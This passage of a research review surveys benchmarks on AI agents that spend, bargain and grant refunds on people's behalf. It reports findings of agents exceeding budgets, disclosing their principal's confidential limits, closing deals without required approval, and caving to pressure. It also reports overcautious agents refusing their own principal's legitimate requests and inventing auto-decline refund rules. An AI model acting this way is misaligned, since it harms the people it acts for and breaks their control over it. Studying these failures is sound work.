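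A larger test supports the same conclusion. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading advice. In one example, a customer signed for a delivery and then found an accessory missing. Two of the five memories describe proportionate solutions (a partial refund and a replacement cable). The other three recommend or justify refunding the entire order.

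Each case ran for three rounds, and the agent's answers were added to its memory after each round. In some trials, simulated users also praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones. On the question-and-answer tasks, GPT-5 gave misled answers in 49% of cases in the first round. By the third round, the rate had risen to 59% without the users' feedback and 78% with it.

These figures cover seven fields, including health and finance, and Xie and colleagues don't report customer service separately. Some of the customer service questions ask for advice on claiming a refund, so the agent isn't deciding whether to pay one. The results support the idea that rewarded mistakes can accumulate, but they don't show how much refunds would grow.

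Memory can also make an agent stingier. In two of the six customer service problems in the test, the agent refuses too much. In one, an agent reads forum posts about dishonest shoppers and then writes a rule that automatically declines certain refund requests from anyone who returns more than 15% of their purchases. In the other, the agent assumes that free earbuds supplied with a phone don't come with a normal warranty.

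Xie and colleagues had more success when the agent could edit its memory. With the biased feedback, a general safety reminder reduced GPT-5's third-round failure rate from 78% to 65%. Tools for checking memories against a web search and correcting them reduced the rate to 46%, still almost three times its first-round rate of 16%.

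## Does a larger budget make a buying agent pay more?

A shopper who lets her agent spend up to $300 on a chair still hopes to pay less. Paying close to $300 is fine if the right chair costs that much, but it would be a problem if the agent paid more for the same chair because she had allowed $300 instead of $200.

In simulated bargaining, some models obtained smaller discounts when buying with a larger budget, and a few agents paid more than the list price. The size of the effect is hard to establish because a low budget rules out expensive deals however well the agent bargains. In tests where prices were fixed and the agent only decided whether to buy, agents allowed to use their own judgment mostly ignored the price until it passed the limit, then stopped buying.

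### Bargaining under five budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other over real products. The tests used a random 50 of the 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties they had collected. They gave both agents the retail price but gave only the seller the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. They instructed the buyer to get the lowest possible price and to reject anything above its budget.

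Nine models played both roles in every possible pairing, and each pair bargained over each product under five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Its five budgets ranged from $17,277, which is 0.8 times the wholesale cost, to $32,394, which is 1.2 times the retail price. The other three were the wholesale cost, the retail price and the midpoint between them.

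The average discount from the retail price fell as the budget rose, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest averages. Nine points would be about $2,400 on the Camry. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to early settlement, in which buyers whose budget was at or above the retail price tended to accept the first offer within budget instead of pressing for a better one.

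### Low budgets leave only the cheap deals

A low budget can raise the average discount without making anyone bargain harder. Suppose an agent bargains the same way whatever its budget, and five sellers make it final offers of $21,596, $23,000, $24,000, $26,000 and $26,500 for the Camry. The agent accepts every offer it can afford.

| Budget | Cars bought | Average price | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
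| $17,277 | 0 | – | – |
| $21,596 | 1 | $21,596 | 20% |
| $24,296 | 3 | $22,865 | 15% |
| $26,995 | 5 | $24,219 | 10% |
| $32,394 | 5 | $24,219 | 10% |

The discount halves between the second and fourth rows, although the agent's bargaining stays the same. The lower budgets remove the expensive purchases from the average. This selection effect alone produces a gap of ten points, slightly larger than the experiment's.

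Another problem is that the lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so a deal can go through only if the buyer exceeds its budget or the seller sells below cost, which their instructions forbid. Zhu and colleagues set the budget this low deliberately, to see whether the agents would walk away. When the budget equals the wholesale cost, that is the only price that breaks neither agent's instructions.

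It therefore matters whether the averages include failed negotiations, and the paper doesn't make this clear. It defines profit and overpayment for completed deals, but it calculates the discount from the last price proposed, without stating that the buyer must have accepted it.

The averages probably include some last offers that nobody accepted, or some deals that broke the budget. Any deal within the lowest budget is at least 20% below the retail price. If the averages covered only deals within budget, buyers with the highest budget must have averaged at least 11% off, because the gap between the two groups was no more than nine points. That seems high, given that in a set of 39 negotiations that seven pairings of models all completed, buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 3% and 6% off, and only those facing weaker sellers got 11% to 17%.

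If they include failed negotiations, the budget may have affected how hard the agents bargained. A buyer that can't afford $24,000 has to keep negotiating, for up to 30 rounds, and the seller may come down further. A buyer with $32,394 can stop at $24,000, even though its instructions are to get the lowest possible price. But a principal still couldn't save nine points by naming a lower budget, because many of the low offers would have come from negotiations that ended without a purchase.

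The fairest comparison is between the two highest budgets, because both allow any price up to retail. The nine-point gap covers all five budgets, so it doesn't isolate the difference between these two, but the overpayment figures do. When the budget equalled the retail price, no buyer exceeded it. When the budget was 20% higher, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models sometimes paid more than retail. They had the retail price, so the larger budget was no reason to exceed it. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not pay more than retail.

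In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, the seller moved its price toward that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. Zhu and colleagues write that they told buyers not to disclose the budget unless necessary, but that line is missing from the full prompt in their appendix, so the instructions may partly explain the overpayment.

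A cleaner test would enforce the same cap on every agent and vary only what each one is told about it. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) uses this design for coding agents, whose budgets cover the cost of running the model.

### Breaches and overpayment

GPT-4o mini exceeded its budget less often than any other buyer, but it was one of the four models that paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it.

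The table gives the share of negotiations in which each model, as the buyer, agreed to a price above its budget. All of these breaches happened under the three budgets below the retail price, so the middle column gives the rate for those budgets alone. The last column shows how often the same model, as the seller, agreed to a price below cost.

| Model | Over budget, all negotiations | Over budget, three lowest budgets | Sold below cost |
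|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Models that negotiated better prices weren't always better at staying within their limits. The weakest models broke their limits most often, but o3 and o4-mini, which were among the best negotiators in the test, exceeded their budgets more often than GPT-4o mini did.

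### Spending with no seller involved

A seller who learns the budget can push the price toward it, so the results of bargaining tests depend on both the buyer's and the seller's behavior. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) has no seller. Its agents answer questions using research tools with different costs. In one part of the test, cheap evidence was enough to answer all 72 questions, but all three models spent more when their budgets were larger. The table shows average spending in the test's own cost units, with ceiling use in brackets.

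| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 (38%) | 62 (26%) | 90 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 (136%) | 161 (67%) | 191 (40%) |
| Gemini | 116 (129%) | 191 (80%) | 248 (52%) |

The largest budget was more than five times the smallest, while spending rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Spending might rise this way because the agent anchors on its budget, or because it sees no benefit in leaving units unspent and so checks its answers more thoroughly.

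The agents didn't reliably spend the extra money where it was useful. Gemini bought deep research, an expensive option, for 19% of these easy questions under the largest budget, compared with 1.4% under the smaller ones. GPT-5.4 never bought it for the easy questions, but it also hardly ever bought it for 115 harder questions that required it. Even with a budget about twice the cost of the research, GPT-5.4 bought it in only three cases.

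Although these were research costs rather than purchases on someone's behalf, they suggest that a budget can influence spending when no counterparty is asking for more.

### Buying at a fixed price

Most online shopping involves no haggling, and the agent only has to decide whether to buy, ask or leave the item. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested sixteen models on this decision, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They based 15 clothing scenarios on concerns raised in Amazon reviews, and added five scenarios about booking hotels.

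At the start of each scenario, everything favoured the purchase. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled her main concern, and she could return it. The researchers then changed one circumstance at a time. In some cases, they raised the price from 12% to 90% of a limit the shopper had stated.

They also varied the shopper's standing instruction across five levels of caution. The most cautious version told the agent to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive ended with "don't bother checking with me".

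Under the three most permissive instructions, the agents bought the item 91% to 99% of the time at every price they saw within the limit. When the item cost 20% more than the limit, they bought it about 0.4% of the time. Even the models that always bought below the limit stopped buying when the price exceeded it.

The limit therefore worked as a cutoff. With a $100 limit, the agents were about as willing to buy a jacket at $90 as at $12, and they almost never bought it at $120. If the shopper had written $150 instead, the agents would probably have bought the $120 jacket without asking.

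The agents had no cheaper offer to choose and nobody to bargain with, so this isn't evidence that they overpaid. An agent that ignores cost would behave this way, but so would one that assumes she would accept any price within the limit.

The price mattered more when the agents were told to "check with me first whenever you are unsure". They then bought clothes 72% of the time when the price was 12% of the spending limit, but only 49% of the time when it was 90%.

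The agents also bought items 89% of the time when the scenario described them as a poor match for the shopper's taste. They bought less often when the product information was missing or contradictory, for instance about whether a shoe fits wide feet. But under the most permissive instruction, they still bought in more than a third of these cases. In 60% of the purchases made on weak information, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

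### What people would let an agent buy

To find out how much a buying agent should do on its own, Shimizu and colleagues asked fifteen people to imagine themselves as the shopper. For each case, the raters chose the most they would allow: not buying, asking first, or buying automatically. They gave 1,110 answers on 270 cases.

Even when everything favoured the purchase, respondents ruled out automatic buying in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they wanted the agent to ask first. The models rarely asked and usually either bought the item or declined it.

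The raters also disagreed with each other, especially about price. When only the price varied, two raters gave the same answer 39% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. So no single price below the limit would suit everyone as the point at which an agent should ask. The raters agreed most about final sales, where 71% of pairs gave the same answer and most people wanted the agent to ask.

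The raters were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake. Two of them also co-wrote the study, although one joined it only after finishing the ratings, and excluding both changed the results little. A more serious problem is that each case has only one set of human answers, which is used regardless of which of the five instructions the agent received. An agent told "don't bother checking with me" has some excuse for buying when a rater would have wanted it to ask first.

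### A checking model and personal policy cards

Shimizu and colleagues tried having a separate, cheaper model check the agent's purchase before it goes through. The checking model reads only the shopper's main concern and the product information. If the information doesn't settle the concern, the model replaces the purchase with a question to the shopper.

The researchers applied this check to decisions that the sixteen models had already made. It would have stopped every purchase based on missing or conflicting information, under all five instructions. The buying model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of them. Under the most permissive instruction, the check would have produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase.

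Some of this success comes from the way the researchers wrote the cases, in which the information was either clearly sufficient or clearly not. The checking model agreed with the researchers' labels 96% of the time. Real product pages are probably harder to judge. The check also ignores price, so it would pass a $90 jacket as readily as a $12 one.

Because people differ so much about price, Shimizu and colleagues also tried tailoring the agent's instructions to each rater. They used each rater's answers to calculate which circumstances made that person more or less willing to let the agent buy. They then added the result to the instructions as a short policy card, with rules such as asking before buying an item that can't be returned.

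Without a card, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the raters would not have allowed it. With the card, the range fell to between 11% and 48%. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 87% to 48%. The cards also made the agents miss more of the purchases that the raters would have allowed, 36% compared with 15% without a card.

These results show that agents can follow such a card, but not that it would suit the person's next purchase, because the researchers tested the cards on the same cases they had used to write them. In a separate, more encouraging test, a simple statistical model fitted to 30 to 40 of a person's answers correctly predicted, in about 79% of new cases for the median rater, whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. Answers about clothes were little help in predicting answers about hotels, at least for the one rater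 who judged all 270 cases.

### "Up to", "around" and "between"

Agents can also spend less than the shopper wanted. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 simulated shopping tasks, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group. Each model attempted the tasks with and without extended reasoning. The agents had to find products that went together, choose the best coupons and keep the final payment, including delivery, within a budget.

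The researchers first found a suitable basket for each task and built the budget around its cost. For a basket that cost about 298 yuan, the acceptable range was 250 to 350 yuan. They then randomly assigned each task one of three wordings. The middle column uses the 298-yuan basket as an example.

| Wording of the budget | Payments that counted as correct | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
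| No more than 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 85% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 87% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 49% |

A maximum should be the easiest budget to meet, because a basket can't be too cheap for it. But "between 250 and 350" and "around 300" had the same acceptable range, and the agents did far better with the explicit range. Because of random assignment, harder tasks are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

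Most of the failures under "around" were payments below the acceptable range, which made up 36% of answers. Another 49% were within the range, so 85% were at or below its upper end, the same share as for the maximum. Li and colleagues suggest that agents often treat "around" as an upper limit.

The researchers set the range after asking 35 people how far a payment could be from a stated amount and still be "about" that amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above. The researchers argue that a much cheaper basket implies lower quality or fewer items, but a shopper who gets everything she asked for at 240 yuan might disagree. The requests also told the agents to make the best use of their coupons, which may have encouraged them to save.

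This tendency to underspend is compatible with the bargaining results. Li and colleagues' agents chose among many products, and no seller was pushing for a higher price. The buyers that paid above retail were bargaining with a seller that had access to their budget and pushed for more of it.

The agents also exceeded the stated limit in about 15% of answers in this basket test, whereas they bought a single fixed-price item that was over the limit in only 0.4% of cases. The basket test was harder because the agent had to add up several products, apply coupons in the right order and include delivery, instead of seeing one price next to the limit. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 86% of all tasks with extended reasoning and 62% without, so at least some of the failures were probably errors in planning or arithmetic.

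A shopper who wants headphones of the quality that $100 usually buys should therefore write "between $85 and $115" rather than "around $100", which may get her a cheaper pair. If she only wants to avoid spending more than $115, a maximum is enough, but she should add that she prefers a lower price for equally good headphones. If she wants the agent to check with her before buying a $110 pair, she needs to tell it the price above which to ask, because a maximum of $115 gives it no reason to.

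## How do agents give ground in a negotiation with a fixed limit?

Suppose the car owner, who asks $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000, meets a buyer who would pay up to $14,000. Any price between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves both better off than no sale. Negotiators call this range between the two reservation prices the zone of possible agreement, and here it is $2,000 wide. If the buyer would pay at most $11,500, there would be no zone, and the owner's agent should leave without a deal.

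Neither side knows the other's limit, so each opens with a price in its own favour and then moves toward its limit. A side's series of offers is its concession path. Suppose the owner's agent gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each new offer, while the buyer's agent opens at $11,000 and gives up 10% of its remaining distance. Each accepts the other's price once it is at least as good as its own next offer would be.

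| Round | Seller asks | Drop from last price | Buyer bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | – | $11,000 |
| 2 | $14,100 | $900 | $11,300 |
| 3 | $13,470 | $630 | $11,570 |
| 4 | $13,029 | $441 | $11,813 |
| 5 | $12,720 | $309 | $12,032 |
| 6 | $12,504 | $216 | $12,229 |
| 7 | $12,353 | $151 | accepts |

The owner's agent stayed within its limit but kept only $353 of the $2,000, or 18%. If it had given up 10% at a time, as the buyer did, the two would have settled in round 11 at $12,954, and the owner would have kept 48%.

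The path also gave the limit away. Each drop is 70% of the one before, so after the third offer a buyer can work out where the prices are heading:

limit = latest price − latest drop × r/(1 − r)

Here r is the latest drop divided by the previous one, 630/900 = 0.7. The estimated limit is $13,470 − $1,470 = $12,000. The buyer can bid $12,050 and wait, although the agent has never mentioned its limit. Language models don't concede by an exact formula, so a real estimate would be rougher, but steadily shrinking concessions still suggest where an agent will stop.

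### How much of the gain models keep

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the zone that each of 13 models kept. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, and a third of the negotiations had no zone. A formula with some randomness set the counterparty's prices, and GPT-5.2 only put the counterparty's moves into words. All the models faced the same set of cases, so the differences in their shares come from how they bargained.

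The table covers eight of the models and three simple programs that always give up a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit. A negotiation without a deal counts as zero in the second column. The labels in the last column are the researchers' own.

| Agent | Share of the zone kept | Deals closed when a zone existed | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% | Anchor and hold |
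| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95.1% | Anchor and hold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 99.7% | Anchor and hold |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% | Balanced |
| Grok 4.20 | 60% | 99.1% | Anchor and concede |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 99.4% | Accepter |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% | Anchor and concede |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 52.2% | Refuser |
| Program, 30% steps | 39% | 99.9% | – |
| Program, 10% steps | 29% | 94.5% | – |
| Program, 1% steps | 27% | 92.2% | – |

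The models very rarely broke their limits. Of the 13 tested, only Qwen3.6-Plus closed a deal when the two sides' limits did not overlap, and it did so once in 600 attempts. A few models made offers beyond their own limit. GLM-5.1, one of the firmest bargainers, did this in 1.3% of its negotiations, while Doubao, which conceded quickly, did it in under 0.1%. As in the budget experiments, respecting a limit and bargaining well within it were separate abilities. Doubao stayed within its limit almost as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude kept a third more of the available money.

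Conceding slowly wasn't enough to do well. The program that moved in 1% steps kept the least of the three, because the counterparty accepted almost none of its offers and it made nearly all its deals by accepting the counterparty's price. In the car example, slower concessions helped because the buyer kept raising its bid regardless.

The counterparty's wording also affected the outcome. Some counterparties used language that matched their true bargaining stance, while others with the same pricing rules spoke neutrally. All 13 models kept one to six percentage points less when the language matched the stance, even though the extra information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly wording, which drew larger concessions, and to pressure, which made the agents' behaviour brittle.

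In a second version with 831 real Amazon products, the zone typically covered about 1% of the allowed price range, compared with 25% in the original test. This time, the agents also had the product's market price. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 71% of the zone, slightly more than before, but Qwen3.6-Plus's share fell from 60% to 49% and GPT-4o mini's from 19% to 9%. The researchers suggest that the stronger models used the market price as a starting point. Holding on to a number seen earlier can therefore help an agent if the number is informative.

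### Opening offers

An opening offer could pull the final price toward itself, an effect called anchoring. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared opening and final terms in 2,160 negotiations over a supply contract. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, negotiated with a copy of itself. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment for a product that cost the seller $30 a unit and would sell in shops for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40).

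When the buyer opened, the correlation between its first proposal and the final deal was 0.86 for payment and 0.91 for quantity. Much of this reflects demand rather than anchoring, because high-demand buyers, who need 80 units, ask for more at the start and get more at the end. Within the high-demand group, the correlation was 0.69 for payment and only 0.35 for quantity. The low-demand group was similar.

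Even the 0.69 doesn't prove that the opening offer affected the final payment, since a tough bargainer may both open low and finish low. To test for an effect, researchers would have to set the opening offers at random. Buyers gained little by going first. They kept 54% of the total gain when they made the first offer and 53% when they didn't.

An agent's concessions should be read in light of its opening offer. In another 1,440 negotiations, Liang and Xu paired the leading models of the three companies with each other. Gemini-3-Pro's first offers claimed 82–92% of the gain for itself. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to open at its cost plus a margin, which was so close to its limit that it had little left to concede. It barely conceded after that, yet it kept only 21% of the gain against Gemini and 34% against GPT-5.2.

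The same thing could happen with the car. An agent that opens at $15,000 and sells for $12,954 concedes $2,046, but it makes its owner $754 more than an agent that opens at $12,300 and sells for $12,200, conceding only $100. If an agent chooses its own opening price, its owner should therefore measure concessions from the asking price or the market price.

### Patience, and limits the agent must calculate

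Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink if they delayed a deal, and this had the largest influence on how they split the gain. A patient agent's profit shrank by 10% with each round of delay, and the least patient agent's by 60%. Buyers kept 71% of the gain when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40% when the positions were reversed.

Some models adapted more than others to being the patient or impatient side. In negotiations between leading models from different companies, Gemini buyers raised their offers by $7.60 a unit when they were the impatient side, but by only $2.10 when they were the patient one. Qwen buyers gave up between $5.50 and $6.70 in every condition, even when they were the patient side.

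Stronger models generally bargained for longer. The three leading models took 3.25 rounds on average to reach a deal with copies of themselves, compared with 2.75 for the three weakest. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed. The stronger model didn't always do better, as Qwen3-Max's results as a seller show.

Liang and Xu also instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the leading models never accepted such a contract, but the weakest group did in 19% of cases. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 36%.

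The same model, GPT-4o mini, never offered or accepted a price beyond its limit in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. This may be because Zhang and colleagues stated the limit as a price, whereas the buyer in the supply contract had to calculate its expected revenue from uncertain sales. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals that Liang and Xu examined, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. An agent given a limit such as "don't sell at a loss" may therefore need a calculator as well as the instruction.

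Agents also revealed information that weakened their position. A buyer who expects high demand should hide this, because a seller who knows it can charge more. Yet high-demand buyers stated it outright in 27% of their messages on average, slightly more often than low-demand buyers did.

### Keeping to a limit and keeping it secret

Liu's benchmark counts how often agents reveal a limit by stating it outright. As in the hospital-bill case, each agent had a range it could accept alone, a range where it had to ask first, and an absolute limit. For a seller or a customer seeking a refund, the limit is a minimum instead of a maximum.

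Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 1,435 negotiations each. The agents could make or accept offers, send documents, ask for a supervisor or consult the principal privately. The models were small to medium-sized and ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

The scripted counterparty opened with a poor offer and, after each rejection, moved a fixed fraction of the way from its current offer to the best terms it could give. Those terms improved when the agent sent useful evidence, such as a receipt, and again when it asked for a supervisor, if one was available. A disclosure counted only if the agent stated the limit and identified it as one, so proposing the same amount did not count.

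The table shows nine of the models and a careful rule-following program that Liu wrote for comparison. The share of the gain is 0% for a deal at the limit and 100% for the best deal a faithful agent could reach. It is negative when bad deals outweigh good ones.

| Agent | Broke the limit | Told the counterparty the limit | Acted without required approval | Average share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
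| Careful program | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 6% | 7% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2% | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5% | 33% | 4% | 16% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 1% | 48% | 2% | 16% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 3% | 74% | 16% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B | 3% | 80% | 20% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26% | 2% | 9% | −34% |

Across all 17 models, agents broke the limit in 1–26% of negotiations and disclosed it to the counterparty in 2–80%. Sixteen of the models disclosed the limit more often than they broke it. The exception was the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which broke the limit more often than it disclosed it.

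The agents seldom needed prompting to disclose their limit. In one set of negotiations, the counterparty either asked for the limit or invented a reason to request private information, and the agents disclosed the limit only one percentage point more often than in the same cases with a cooperative counterparty. Direct questions about the limit may have had a larger effect, because this figure combines them with requests for other facts.

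In one case, an internet provider had offered Gemma-4-26B's principal a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165, but in the same sentence threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides could agree "at or above $145". The provider settled at $145, exactly the principal's limit.

The models acted without a required approval in 2–23% of negotiations, either by making a deal in the ask-first band or by sharing a protected document. Liu doesn't give separate rates for the two. Asking would have used only one of the agent's ten turns, and the simulated principal approved every offer that met the limit. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements made after such a change met only the old limit.

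Of the 13,755 agreements, 48% involved a breach, meaning a broken limit, a missing approval or a disclosure of confidential information. The rate was 18% for Gemma-4-26B and 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Of the agreements with a breach, 29% were still better for the principal than the limit, so a principal who looked only at the price would have been satisfied with them.

### What disclosure costs

As described earlier, adding one sentence that stated the limit eliminated the careful program's share of the gain and cut its agreements from 82% of negotiations to 60%. Liu repeated this test with two language models, changing the agent's first message to include a sentence that stated the limit. Only the counterparty received that sentence.

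The sentence reduced Gemma-4-E4B's share of the gain by 30 percentage points and Qwen3.5-4B's by 32 points in cases where the agent reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't disclosed the limit on its own. The average loss over all cases was smaller, at 21 and 12 points respectively, partly because the agents had already revealed their limit in many of them.

These losses are close to a worst case, because language models that know a limit often exploit it less fully than Liu's scripted counterparty does. But some do exploit it, like the sellers in the previous section that moved their price toward a disclosed budget.

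Stronger models may be better at using knowledge of the other side's limit. Zhang and colleagues told some agents the other side's true limit, how urgently it wanted a deal and how tough it was. With this information, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 matched a reference program designed to bargain almost perfectly. GPT-4o mini closed only about 2% of the gap between its usual results and the program's. In some of the researchers' other tests, leading models made less use of hidden information.

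An agent can therefore end at its limit without being generous. The customer got the $145 credit, the lowest amount she would have accepted, because her agent revealed that number. The result is the same as if the agent had given way to please the company, but telling it to be less generous wouldn't stop it from revealing the limit.

An agent that keeps its limit secret will still accept worse terms if it settles before using the evidence and appeals available to it. Gemma-4-26B disclosed its limit in only 2% of negotiations and reached as many agreements as the careful program, but it secured less than half as much of the gain. When a company refused to move, Gemma asked for a supervisor 56% of the time, while the program always did.

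### Does an order to keep the limit private cost good deals?

A principal can tell the agent to keep the limit private, but an agent that takes this too far might refuse reasonable requests or leave without a deal. Li and Shi tested 13 models for both leaks and excessive refusals in situations such as selling a car or screening messages for someone. They ran each situation without special instructions and with a prompt listing seven loyalty rules.

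The rules required the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger who might be lying, to refuse requests without describing what it was withholding, and to keep every offer strictly inside the limit. With the rules, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but GPT-5 mini's rose from 44% to 76%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B already refused too much without the rules, and as a group they did worse with them.

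In these refusals, agents failed to do something legitimate, such as summarising the principal's own notes on request, rather than rejecting a deal. With the rules alone, an agent refused its own principal in nine of 12 cases chosen to test this. Labelling each message to show whom the agent was talking to reduced the refusals to three.

Liu provides evidence about lost deals from tests of the same loyalty rules in the negotiation benchmark. Liu also tested a checklist of an agent's duties and a code check that blocks unauthorized agreements. All the tests used Qwen3.5-9B.

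| Version | Deals closed | Share of the gain | Broke the limit | Acted without approval | Disclosed something confidential | Right outcome and no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 59% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 54% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties | 55% | 10% | 3% | 8% | 49% | 30% |
| Loyalty rules | 26% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 23% |
| Code check | 54% | 16% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 33% |

The loyalty rules reduced disclosures, but they also cut the number of deals by more than half and left the principal with less of the gain. One possible reason is that, under the rules, agents should say less when in doubt, but sending evidence improves the best terms that Liu's counterparty will give. The rules also forbid accepting a price exactly at the limit, although this explains little of the lost gain because such a deal is worth no more than the limit.

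The code check stopped agents from breaking their limits and prevented nearly all unapproved actions, but agents revealed their limits no less often, because the check doesn't read their messages. To stop an agent from writing "we can't go below $145", a company would have to check its messages before they go out or not tell the agent the number.

Li and Shi argue that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural. They trained small models in several ways to overcome it, but whenever they reduced one problem, the other got worse. They also cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic removed some training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents because it had contributed to dishonesty. The new model was more honest but worse at negotiating.

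Liu's results give some reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable for price limits. With no loyalty rules, Gemma-4-26B rarely disclosed its limit and still closed 82% of its negotiations, while Nemotron-3.5-30B disclosed its limit in 80% and closed only 44%. Li and Shi's test covers many kinds of secrets, and some may be harder than a single number to protect without refusing legitimate requests.

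## Do pressure and emotion get more money out of an agent?

Suppose two customers each receive the $70 coffee grinder two days late, and the agent offers each a $15 voucher. The first writes back three times to say she deserves at least $50, but adds no new facts. The second sends a receipt for the $40 she spent hiring a coffee machine for a party because the grinder hadn't come. If the agent raises both offers to $55, it has responded sensibly to the second customer and given in to the first.

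Mohsin and colleagues express this difference as two conditions. Pressure independence means that claims of authority, emotional appeals and repeated disagreement don't change the answer if the evidence stays the same. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer does change when the evidence changes, however hard the person pushes. To test the shop's agent, one could run the grinder complaint with and without the receipt, and run each version with and without the repeated demands. The demands should not change the payment, and the receipt should raise it by about $40 either way. An agent that pays everyone $15 meets the first condition but not the second.

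Mohsin and colleagues count both failures as sycophancy. Only the first customer's extra $40 fits the usual meaning of the word, since ignoring a receipt doesn't please the customer. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test designed not to penalize empathy, likewise looks for reversals under pressure "without new reasons". By that standard, an agent can apologize more warmly because a customer is upset, but it needs a reason to offer a larger voucher.

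Anger can sometimes be a reason to grant more, because it carries information. In the earlier model, the careful agent grants $44 when the customer's satisfaction is worth at most $120 to the shop. If her anger shows that she is about to leave, and keeping her is worth $180, the best grant rises to $60. But anyone can write an angry message, and the agent usually can't tell who would leave. Calm customers would learn to fake anger if it reliably got them an extra $16.

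### Upset customers and angry buyers

Simulated returns provide the closest test of whether a customer's manner affects a refund. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests that Amazon's published policy doesn't settle, for example because it is unclear when an item counts as unused. They paired each request with ten customers, all played by GPT-4o mini. The agents were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

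In Borkakoty and colleagues' study, extraverted and neurotic customers got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones, even though personality had no bearing on which outcomes the policy could support. The ten customers also differed in age, income and purchase history, and a shop might want its agent to be more lenient with a loyal customer. With so few customers, the effect of personality is hard to separate from these other differences. The study recorded the type of outcome, such as a full refund, a replacement or a refusal, so it doesn't show how much more money a customer gets by being difficult.

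In bargaining, anger mostly ended the conversation. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, had language models buy and sell 350 products, from groceries to houses. They told each agent to show one of five emotions or gave it none, and tried all 36 buyer-seller combinations. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each bargaining with a copy of itself.

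| Buyer's emotion | Reached a deal | Buyer rejected the offer | Ran out of rounds | Average discount in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 29% | 30% | 41% | 10% |
| None | 15% | 57% | 28% | 9% |
| Surprise | 13% | 56% | 31% | 8% |
| Sadness | 6% | 59% | 35% | 10% |
| Fear | 4% | 55% | 42% | 17% |
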